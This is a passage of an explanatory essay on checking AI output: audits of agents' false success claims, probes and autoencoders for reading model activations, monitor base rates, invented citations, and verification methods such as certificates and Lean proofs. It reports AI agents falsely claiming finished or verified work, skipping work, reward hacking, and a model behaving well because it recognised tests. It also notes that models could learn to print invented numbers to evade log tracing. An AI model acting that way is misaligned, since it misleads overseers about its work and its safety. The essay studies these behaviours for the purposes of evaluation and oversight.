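| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55 | 26 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 38 | 49 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 35 | 31 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 15 | 10 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made 40 false claims of success and passed only 21 tasks, so its claim to have finished a task was weak evidence that it had. Claude Opus 5 passed 22 and made 17 false claims. Some false claims involved a concrete defect, such as a missing file or a wrong value in work that the agent had described as verified. About half of Sonnet's were milder. In these, it typically reported that all checks had passed when its own figures were already below the required standard.

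The two kinds of false account are only weakly related. Sonnet made the most false claims but rarely gave an answer without doing the work, while GPT-5.6 Sol skipped the work on about half the tasks. Checking only whether agents' claims were true would produce a different ranking from checking only how they reached their answers.

Running the grading script again checks correctness only by the script's standard. If the script rejects good work, as some graders in the earlier audits did, it will reject the same work the second time, and an honest agent will appear to have made a false claim. Sediqin and colleagues reduce this risk by separating failures of substance from failures of packaging, such as a missing label in a file. An agent can get credit for work that failed only on packaging if the values in it match the expert's. None of the candidates qualified, because their values differed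 from the reference. The reference itself could still be wrong, but even if one in ten of the claims counted as false was actually true, Sonnet would still have made about 50 false claims.

A false claim isn't necessarily a lie. Sediqin and colleagues use the word "lie", but they point out that they show only that the report was false, not that the agent knew it was. MASK tries to determine whether a model knows its claim is false. That may make little difference to a company that is about to rely on the work.

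Reading an agent's message is a poor substitute for checking its work. Sediqin and colleagues cite *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani and colleagues, 2026), in which AI judges tried to spot false claims of success and tended to trust confident language. No judge had an AUROC above 0.65, which means that, given one false claim and one true one, a judge would rate the false one as more suspicious at most 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

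Logs can also reveal problems when the result is right. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that agents had broken the required procedure in 27 to 78 per cent of reported successes. For example, an agent might pay the correct amount on an invoice without obtaining the required second signature, and a check of the payment alone would miss the violation.

Tracing answers through the log usually misses a number that an agent invents and has a short program print, because the number then appears in the results of a command. Sediqin and colleagues tested this by planting the right answer in runs that the method had cleared. The method flagged 36 of 38 runs when nothing in the log accounted for the planted value, but only 2 of 45 when a script had written it. This weakness could matter much more if developers used the method as a training reward, because a model could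 learn to print its invented numbers.

The method can also err in the other direction. An answer with no calculation in the log might come from a calculation the model did internally. Sediqin and colleagues checked all 63 of these verdicts for Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Sol by hand against the log and agreed with every one, but the log can't show what a model calculated internally. If models get better at working without written steps, as Lindsey reports for Mythos 5.2, a missing calculation will become weaker evidence that the model invented the answer.

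Only 19 of 84 recorded passes (23 per cent) survived all of Sediqin and colleagues' checks, which looked for false claims of success and also required the grading script to confirm the pass and the agent to get consistent results over five runs. The other 65 were not necessarily wrong. Twenty of them came from tasks on which the agent's results varied, and an agent that succeeds in three runs out of five may have succeeded in the recorded one. False claims of success ruled out only seven of the 84, as expected, because an agent that has passed has usually succeeded and can truthfully say so.

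On Terminal-Bench, where the agents included newer models, 76 of 180 recorded passes (42 per cent) survived the same checks. GPT-6.1 Sol made fewer false claims than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) likewise covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Google's accident is a reason to ask whether researchers measured any such decline in the models' work or in what the models wrote about their work.

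### Reading internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations, which are the internal activity in the table at the start of this section. Training can change what a model writes about a shortcut without removing the information it uses to take it, so researchers hope to find that information in the activations.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recognise a pattern in a model's activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it quickly enough to monitor agents in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. A probe also depends on its labelled examples. If researchers found the hacks in those examples by reading the models'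 reasoning, the probe might learn to recognise hacks that appear in the reasoning but miss those that don't, which are the ones they need it to detect.

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect, whereas a natural language autoencoder turns activations into ordinary text and so can reveal things that nobody thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

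A close reconstruction shows that the description carried information about the activation, but not that the description is true as a person would read it. Suppose the activation encodes that the user is a nurse, but the first copy always describes nurses as "doctor". The second copy can learn to turn "doctor" back into the activation for a nurse, so a description that misleads the reader could still produce a perfect reconstruction. Both copies start from a model that can already write English, which probably makes such private codes less likely. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, even though the results read as plausible.

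The researchers therefore checked their findings by other means. Some properties have a known answer, such as a user's occupation when the conversation reveals it, and the descriptions became more informative about these during training. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed their case studies with independent methods. In a test with a planted fault, auditing agents that had the tool did better than those without it.

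Another kind of tool lists the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens, which discards noisy data and filters out spurious words. In their preliminary tests, the new lens was also more reliable at finding the intermediate results that a model uses. If a model has to name the capital of the country where a certain river ends, for example, the country should appear on the list before the answer. These tests matter because filtering alone could make a list look more sensible without making it more accurate.

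Changing a model's internal activity and watching what it does gives stronger evidence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in every case on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Lindsey's team subtracted the pattern of activity that went with this recognition as the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to roughly 8 per cent. Someone who read only the model's answers would have thought its behaviour had improved.

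The 8 per cent figure is rough. Subtracting the pattern removed only part of the effect, so the true rate could be higher. But altering a model's activity can also disturb the model in other ways. In the planted-fault audits described earlier, a tool that pushed models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have.

Anthropic already bases monitors for deployed models on tools that translate the models' activity into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI also describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

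A monitor can be useful even if it is too inaccurate to rely on alone. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of these sessions while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. In a million sessions, it would flag 90 of the 100 bad ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers could look for evidence in about 10,000 logs instead of a million. But if a company automatically shut down every flagged session, more than 99 per cent of the shutdowns would be mistakes, and ten bad sessions would still get through.

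## Which errors survive plausibility checks?

A reviewer who opens a log or a source document needs some idea of what to look for, which depends on why the error passed the earlier checks. The misread invoice total passed because it was a normal amount. A restaurant order that leaves out the customer's allergy passes because it lists no allergy for the software to check. Roughly seven kinds of error get through, and catching them requires different evidence.

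### Normal values and misplaced ones

An AI system wrote in an investment report that the UK's competition authority had closed its investigation into Amazon's marketplace in February 2024. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of such reports, compared this with the government page the system had cited, which gives the closing date as 3 November. Any sensible plausibility rule for closing dates would accept February 2024, so someone has to open the cited page to find the error. Narrowing the range of accepted dates wouldn't help much, because a range wide enough for every possible closing date also includes hundreds of wrong ones.

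A value can also appear in the source but describe something else. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) gives the example of an article that quoted an earlier study as having 42 patients, when the study had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A program that searched the study for "42" would find it, so the check has to compare both the number and what it counts.

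Strong models still make this kind of mistake. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper online and used the paper's starting data instead of the data specified in the problem. Without web access, it didn't make this mistake.

### A wrong unit

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because two programs used different units. The spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to slow the spinning wheels that kept it pointing the right way, and each firing pushed it slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the size of each push, and the navigators used the results to work out the spacecraft's path. The specification required newton-seconds, but the program gave pound-force seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds,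 so the navigation software underestimated every push by that factor. The spacecraft should have passed about 226 kilometres above Mars, but it came within about 57 kilometres, which was too low to survive.

According to NASA's investigation board, formatting errors and wrong data about the spacecraft's orientation kept the navigators from using these files for the first four months of the flight. Engineers had fixed those problems by April 1999, and the files then loaded properly even though they gave every push in the wrong unit. Within about a week the navigators saw signs that the files understated the pushes, but nobody traced the problem to the units until after the spacecraft was lost.

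A range check can catch some unit errors, such as an adult's weight entered in grams instead of kilograms, because the figure is a thousand times too large. But thruster firings vary in size, so a push that is 4.45 times too small can look like an ordinary small push. Requiring a unit label might not have helped either, because the program could have labelled its output "newton-seconds" and still calculated it in pound-force seconds. Running the program on a firing whose effect the engineers already knew would have exposed the mistake.

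### Invented values

When a document doesn't contain a value, a model should return a blank or an error message, but it may make up a value instead. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-4.1-mini had to turn a phone call to an insurer into a record. The caller was a shopkeeper whose customer had slipped on a wet floor. The record had a section for insured objects, such as cars and houses, which should have been empty because the caller didn't mention any. The model entered an object of type "Other" with the identifier "OBJ-000001".

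That looks like an identifier from a company database. It would pass a rule that every object must have an identifier, but a search of the transcript would find nothing to support it.

Coding assistants can write the same fault into a program. Suppose a company asks one for a function that looks up the exchange rate from a given currency to the euro.

```python
def exchange_rate(currency):
    try:
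        return fetch_rate(currency)
    except ConnectionError:
        return 1.0
```

If the rate service is down, the function returns an exchange rate of 1.0, and an invoice for 1,325 dollars goes into the accounts as 1,325 euros. The rate is positive and plausible in size, and testing while the service is working won't reveal the problem. To find it, a tester can disconnect the service and check whether the program stops with an error, as a correct program would.

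Agents that do data analysis and other professional work also invent values to fill gaps. Sediqin and colleagues couldn't trace some of these values to anything in the agents' logs.

Models with web search can also invent sources. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and research agents cited. Between 3 and 13 per cent of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent had archived copies, which shows that they once worked, but none of the dead links from four of OpenAI's search models did. This suggests that the four models made addresses up instead of copying them from search results, although each gave only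 300 to 400 links.

### Something left out

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak had AI systems review ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors, some made by changing text and others by deleting it. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions.

Litvak had removed the details of one paper's pre-registration (a public record of the planned analysis) and the paper's statement that it reported every measure and exclusion. Without them, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only those that worked. None of the systems flagged the missing information.

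A rule can detect a missing statement only if somebody has listed what should be there. With that list, even a reviewer who knew no psychology could catch the deletion. If the original text is available, an ordinary program can compare the two versions and list every missing sentence. Language models are surprisingly bad at this. In AbsenceBench, a test Litvak cites, they struggled to find removed passages even when they had both versions.

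### Three tests for a citation

A citation has to look like a reference, the work it refers to has to exist, and that work has to support the claim. Each of these takes more evidence to check than the one before.

Invented references usually pass a plausibility check. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, found a reference that combined the title and venue of a real paper with the names of prominent researchers who hadn't written it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that real researchers named on invented references have 69 per cent more publications than those named on comparable real references. An expert skimming a reference list would therefore see familiar names.

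The second test requires a database. Zhao and colleagues looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. About 1.5 per cent matched nothing, but many of these were real works that the databases lacked or the software had misread. The researchers therefore counted only the increase over the rate before ChatGPT. They estimated that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

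Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) covers a stricter audit of biomedical papers, which Maxim Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet*. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The two audits' estimates of how common such references are differ widely. The University of Eastern Finland, where one of the *Lancet* audit's authors works, reports that the audit found 4,046 among 97.1 million references, or one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues estimate one in 370 for biomedical papers in August 2025. The audits cover different periods, but much of the gap probably comes from their methods. According to Practical Neurology, the *Lancet* audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, which an invented reference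 is less likely to have. Its designers also estimated how many of its findings were right, but not how many fabrications it missed. Neither audit proves that a language model wrote any particular reference, though Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in papers whose style suggested AI use.

Peer review lets many invented references through. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 of them in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references from three language-technology conferences held in 2024 and 2025. Both studies cover only accepted papers, so they can't show how many invented references reviewers stopped. Zhao and colleagues followed references from biology preprints into journals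 and found that 85 per cent of the invented ones were still there after publication.

Software can check whether a reference exists, but current tools make many mistakes. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) checked 104 references by hand and ran five of these tools on them. The last column uses the earlier formula to calculate how much evidence a pass provides.

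| Tool | Bad references missed, out of 33 | Real references flagged, out of 71 | Evidence from a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 | 4.0 bits |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 | 3.1 bits |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 | 2.3 bits |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 | 0.7 bits |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 | −0.1 bits |

HalRef accepted a slightly larger share of the bad references than of the real ones, so a pass from it was no evidence that a reference was real. RefChecker missed only one bad reference but flagged half the real ones. At that rate, it would raise about 500 false alarms on a list of 1,000 references with three invented ones. The sample came from only three documents, and many of the mistakes happened because the tools misread a PDF or a database lacked the work.

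A faulty checker can make errors seem far more common than they are. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its first version, which had reported that 17 per cent of the references in surveys of language-model research were phantoms. The software had misread and misclassified the references. The new audit used the surveys' source files and put the rate at about 0.14 per cent. If that is right, fewer than one in a hundred of the original flags could have been correct.

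Links are easier to check. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their own links, the share of dead links fell from 5–16 per cent to under 1 per cent. But a model can pass this test by replacing a dead link with any live one, whether or not the new page supports the claim.

### Does the source support the claim?

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) applied successive tests to the citations in reports by 14 models. A program extracted each cited sentence and fetched the linked page. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

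| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A link checker would have accepted almost all of GPT-5.4's citations, since only one link failed in 2,159 checks, but fewer than half of the citations supported the facts they were cited for. More searching reduced the share of supported facts, which fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150. At least 95 per cent of GPT-5.4's links still led to pages on the right topic.

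The method may have caused some of the failures. When a citation stood at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been meant to cover. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about. But *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) also found that many citations failed to support their claims. Between 30 and 46 per cent of chatbots' claims were supported by the citation directly after them, though some of the others had support elsewhere in the search results.

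Human authors misquote their sources too. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies of medical writing, covering about 32,000 quotations, and found that 16.9 per cent misrepresented the source, about half of them seriously. One article claimed that short-term memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited work that didn't mention the condition. The error rate hasn't improved since such studies began in the 1980s. The human rate is lower than the failure rates in the table, but the human studies used different definitions and the models date from early 2026 or before.

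An AI system that reads the source can catch many of these errors. *ScientistCrew* (2026) tested this with a set of AI agents that write and check papers. It changed some citations to point to the wrong paper and widened some claims beyond their evidence. The checking agents found every planted error in all three repetitions. They raised two false alarms about untouched claims and none about untouched citations. This was a small test by the tool's developers, but the errors were realistic. For example, one sentence about robust loss functions cited a paper on the related topic of loss correction.

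### When output and checker share a mistake

A second model may approve a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. One problem in *TheoPhysEval* concerns an object related to a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. Solving it requires adapting equations from a published paper on a similar problem in five dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, which come from different companies, both used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Without web access, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all calculated lengths of curves where the problem required areas of surfaces.

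If one of these models had solved the problem itself and then graded another's answer, it might well have confirmed the error. MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a guide for researchers, says that agreement between two models gives only "modest additional confidence" and doesn't replace checking the source. The benchmark had better evidence in this case because one of the five-dimensional paper's authors had spent about a day adapting the original calculation.

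### When the reference is wrong

Experts also make mistakes. Chandra and colleagues at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answers to these problems were all correct, which brought its score to 49 out of 50. If there were five such problems, it would have scored 44 out of 50 with the uncorrected answer key, or 88 per cent instead of 98.

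The researchers found these errors because a strong model's answers differed from the reference answers. If a model had made the same mistake as the expert, it would have received credit and nobody would have had a reason to check. A shared mistake is less likely here than in a multiple-choice test, because most of the answers were numbers that a model couldn't guess. The problem extends beyond this benchmark. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also reports broken evaluations, which experts discovered when they regraded the answers.

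Datasets for structured output have more obvious faults. Goh and Mueller found substantial errors in every public one they reviewed. In one, an email contains the phrase "the examination date, 18/01/1960", and the date is labeled in the reference answer as a date of birth. The label is plausible because 1960 is a more likely year for the recipient's birth than for the exam, but it contradicts the email, so a model that read the email correctly would lose marks.

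A consistency check can reveal some of these faults. In another dataset, the reference end date for a five-year lease starting on 1 January 2009 is 31 December 2014. Five years would end on 31 December 2013, which is the date on the lease's registration certificate. The contract contains the later date, so the labeller probably copied it accurately.

Sometimes no answer can be consistently right. In a dataset of financial news, the reference answers label "assets" as a financial entity in one sentence but not in another that uses the word the same way. The fault is in the specification, so checking the labels against the text more carefully won't settle which is right. Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which sells tools for finding such errors, but anyone can check their examples against the quoted text.

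### How many planted errors do reviewers find?

Researchers can test reviewers of scientific papers the same way they test auditors of models, by planting known errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent papers with nine major errors each to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors (29 per cent) in the first paper.

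AI reviewers have found a larger share in recent tests, though on different papers and errors. In Litvak's test, the best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors and the worst found 30. Running the same model three times added nothing, but different systems missed different errors, and together they found 93. Pooling them requires a lot of reading. The eleven systems in Litvak's ranking made 3,641 comments on ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates, and nobody checked how many of the comments were right.

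*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on 90 planted errors, and it found 60 per cent of them. The checker also reported 316 mistakes in 60 published AI papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of these (83 per cent), an average of more than four per paper. If the checker also found 60 per cent of the mistakes in these papers, they contained about seven each on average.

The share of errors that reviewers find depends heavily on where the evidence is. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They compared twelve AI reviewers, including their own, Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers. Claude Code, in the third row, is an agent that can run code and fetch papers but doesn't have to.

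| Reviewer, on astrophysics papers | Misquoted sources found | Errors in numbers | Errors in mathematics | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence request | 9.3% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 20.9% | 79.1% | 55.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% |

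A reviewer can often find a wrong percentage by recalculating it from other numbers in the paper, and Claude Code did so by writing short programs. A misquotation may look reasonable until someone reads the source. Even Skepthical missed more than half of these errors.

On machine-learning papers, reading the sources gave no clear advantage. Opus 4.7 with detailed instructions found at least 57.8 per cent of the misquoted sources, compared with 53.3 per cent for Skepthical. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models had learned more of the machine-learning literature in training, which could substitute for reading the cited paper. But the errors may also have been easier to find, because Gemini 3.1 Pro planted them, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted those in the astrophysics papers. Each field had only about 45 misquotations, so the rates are uncertain by 10 percentage points or more.

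Tests with planted errors also cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly every error, and it took several rounds of adding deletions to make it harder. Litvak also spread the errors evenly over many categories, while real papers may contain more of some kinds than others. If omissions are the most common errors in real papers, 71 per cent is too high an estimate of the detection rate there.

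### Which check catches which error

| Error | Documented case | Why it passes | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value in the normal range | The closing date of the Amazon investigation | It is an ordinary date | Opening the cited page |
| Right value, wrong thing | 42 abscesses reported as 42 patients | The number is in the source | Comparing the number together with what it counts |
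| Wrong unit | The Mars Climate Orbiter | The number has a believable size | Running the program on a case with a known answer |
| Omission | The missing pre-registration details | There is nothing to test | A checklist, or a comparison with the original |
| Invented value | The insured object "OBJ-000001" | It looks like a real identifier | Tracing the value to the source text |
| Unsupported claim | The claim about Korsakoff's syndrome | The cited work exists | Reading the work for that claim |
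| Mistake shared with the checker | The five-dimensional formulas | A second model may make the same mistake | A solution worked out by a different route |

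## How can truth be checked without an answer key?

Many errors in the last section were found because somebody already knew the right answer. Software testers use the word "oracle" for anything that supplies the right output for a given input. They often have to work without one, which they call the oracle problem. For example, if a program simulates a new aircraft wing, the testers may have nothing to compare its output with.

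*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) sorts tasks by how hard it is to check an answer compared with producing it. Anyone can click on a link to see whether the page exists. But checking a translation more or less means translating the text again, and checking a number that a model took from one of a million irregular PDFs means opening that PDF and finding the table. Developers often ask a second model to check the first. The essay calls this circular, because a second model adds little credibility when checking is nearly as hard as solving. That is a little too strong, since a second model that commits to its own answer before judging the first adds an independent attempt.

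### Certificates and program checkers

Some outputs come with a certificate, which is extra information that makes them easy to check. If a program reports that 8,051 isn't prime and also returns the factors 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them to confirm the claim without knowing how the program found them. Cook mentions certificates for optimisation, solving equations and prime numbers.

A certificate can even show that no better answer exists. Suppose a paint factory earns 3 euros on each litre of red and 2 euros on each litre of blue. It can make at most 400 litres in total, of which at most 300 can be red. A program outputs a plan of 300 litres of red and 100 of blue, which earns 1,100 euros. As a certificate, it returns the instruction to double the total limit and add the red limit, which gives 2 × 400 + 300 = 1,100. For any plan, doubling the total litres and adding the litres of red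 counts each litre of red three times and each litre of blue twice, which equals the profit in euros. The factory can therefore confirm, without trying other plans, that none can earn more than 1,100 euros.

Not every answer has a known short certificate. The problem 3-SAT is to decide whether a set of on-off switches can meet every condition in a list, where each condition requires at least one of three particular switches to be in a stated position. If some setting of the switches meets every condition, that setting is the certificate. If no setting does, a program could show why each one fails, but 100 switches have 2^100 settings. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every such case.

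*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) introduced a more general tool, the program checker, which is a second program that examines the first program's output for one input. To do this, it may run the first program on other inputs. The checker almost always accepts if the first program is right on every input, and almost always rejects if the output for this input is wrong. A research grant abstract on Grantome describes this as a compromise between proving a whole program correct, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

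Suppose a program decides whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points, and it reports that networks G and H are different. A checker can test this answer without comparing the networks itself. It secretly picks G or H by coin toss, shuffles the names in that network, and asks the program whether the result is the same as G. If G and H are different, a working program can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled network could equally well have come from either, so the program can only guess which one the checker picked. If the program was wrong about G and H, its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

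### A random test of a matrix product

Freivalds' test checks the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) without multiplying them together. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The right product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a program returns a matrix C with 52 in place of 50. The test picks a random vector r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the resulting vector with C times r. If C is the right product, the two vectors always agree.

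| r | B times r | A times that | C times r | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 52) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 95) | Fail |

Two of the four vectors expose the error, so a random one misses it half the time. For a wrong product of any size, at least half of the possible vectors expose the error. Suppose an entry in some column of C is wrong, and every position of r is fixed except the one that multiplies that column. Switching this position from 0 to 1 changes the two sides of the comparison by different amounts, so they can't agree both times, and at least one of the two vectors exposes the error.

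The chance that a wrong product passes 20 trials, each with a fresh random vector, is at most 1 in 2^20, or less than one in a million. Since a right product always passes, passing all 20 gives at least 20 bits of evidence that the product is right. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while 20 trials take about 60 million.

The share of errors that casting out nines misses depends on the kind of error. Here, every wrong product has at most a one-half chance of passing, because the checker chooses r at random. Extra trials are also independent by design, unlike extra AI judges. Both advantages require the checker to choose r after C is final. If the checker always used (1, 0), a model trained against it could learn to put anything in the second column without being caught.

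### Checking how outputs change

Few tasks have a test as good as Freivalds'. Metamorphic testing only requires testers to know how the output should change when they change the input. Someone who doesn't know the total of an invoice still knows that reordering the lines shouldn't change it, and that doubling every quantity should double the total. If a model's outputs break such a rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the tester doesn't know which. The rule can also be wrong, as the doubling rule would be if the supplier gave discounts on large orders.

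Suppose a model adds VAT at 20 per cent instead of 25. It returns a total of 1,590.00 euros for the invoice with a net amount of 1,325.00 euros, and 3,180.00 for the same invoice with doubled quantities. The second total is twice the first, so the test passes, but the right totals are 1,656.25 and 3,312.50. Each rule is only a necessary condition for correctness, and outputs that are wrong in the same way will still satisfy it. Likewise, a medical chatbot should recommend the same dose when only the patient's name changes, but it could recommend the same wrong dose both times.

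Several rules together can sometimes determine the answer. Suppose an invoice's total depends only on its net amount, and the total for two invoices combined always equals the sum of their separate totals. Then the total must be a fixed multiple of the net amount, and one invoice with a known total determines all the others. But testers can try only some of the possible combinations of invoices. For most tasks people give language models, nobody knows a set of rules that allows only one answer.

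### Machine-checked proof

A computer can check a proof if a person or a model writes the theorem and the proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean. Lean's kernel then checks that every step follows by the rules of logic. According to the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, the kernel has only a couple of thousand lines of code, and nobody needs to trust anything else that helped to find the proof. The kernel will reject any bad proof a model produces.

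On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof in Lean, and Anthropic released its own. The hypothesis, from 1999, is about how long it takes to solve 3-SAT. Trying every setting of a 3-SAT problem's n true-or-false variables takes 2^n attempts. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis was that for some constant c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume this or something stronger.

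Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a less important factor, it is

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

where the O allows for a constant multiplier. The exponent is n times a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any c it eventually falls below cn, and the hypothesis is false. The Lean proof establishes a slightly slower time, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. That quantity also shrinks towards zero, so the slower time refutes the hypothesis too.

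The kernel shows that the theorem in the file is true, but not that it is the theorem people meant. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's notes: "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says." Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that readers could compare it with the paper. AI models had already compared the Lean proof with the printed one, but they were instances of the same models that had written the proof, so they could have shared a misreading.

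Outsiders have since checked much of the translation. Szeider reports in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, with the slower time. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, noticed that both Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers give times for an ordinary computer. On 6 November, Toledo reported machine checks that connect the two, although some of the steps are still in prose. Toledo says no theorem shows that the Lean definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one, so this still has to be judged by reading them.

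Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) presented another a month later. A reader who distrusts the Lean translation can work through one of these instead.

Even a correct theorem may not have the practical use people hoped for. Szeider calculated that the algorithm behind OpenAI's main theorem tries every setting of the variables whenever the input has fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm won't solve any real 3-SAT problem faster, although its existence refutes the hypothesis.

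### Formal statements that miss the meaning

Suppose someone wants to state in Lean that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a maximum. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three versions that all look reasonable. The first is faithful. The second is false because it leaves out the condition that the set isn't empty, and an empty set has no point where the function could reach a maximum. The third reverses the order of "there is" and "for every", so it requires only that for every point there is some point at least as high, rather than one point at least as high as all the others. This is trivially true, since each point is as high as itself. Lean's kernel would accept a proof of the third version, even though that proof wouldn't show that the function reaches a maximum.

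Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines both 2 − 3 and 2 ÷ 0 as 0. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks for such problems on about 10,000 formal statements from five benchmarks and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also proved a defect, for example by finding a counterexample to the theorem or showing that its assumptions contradict each other. Many of the variants overlap, so these figures don't give an error rate.

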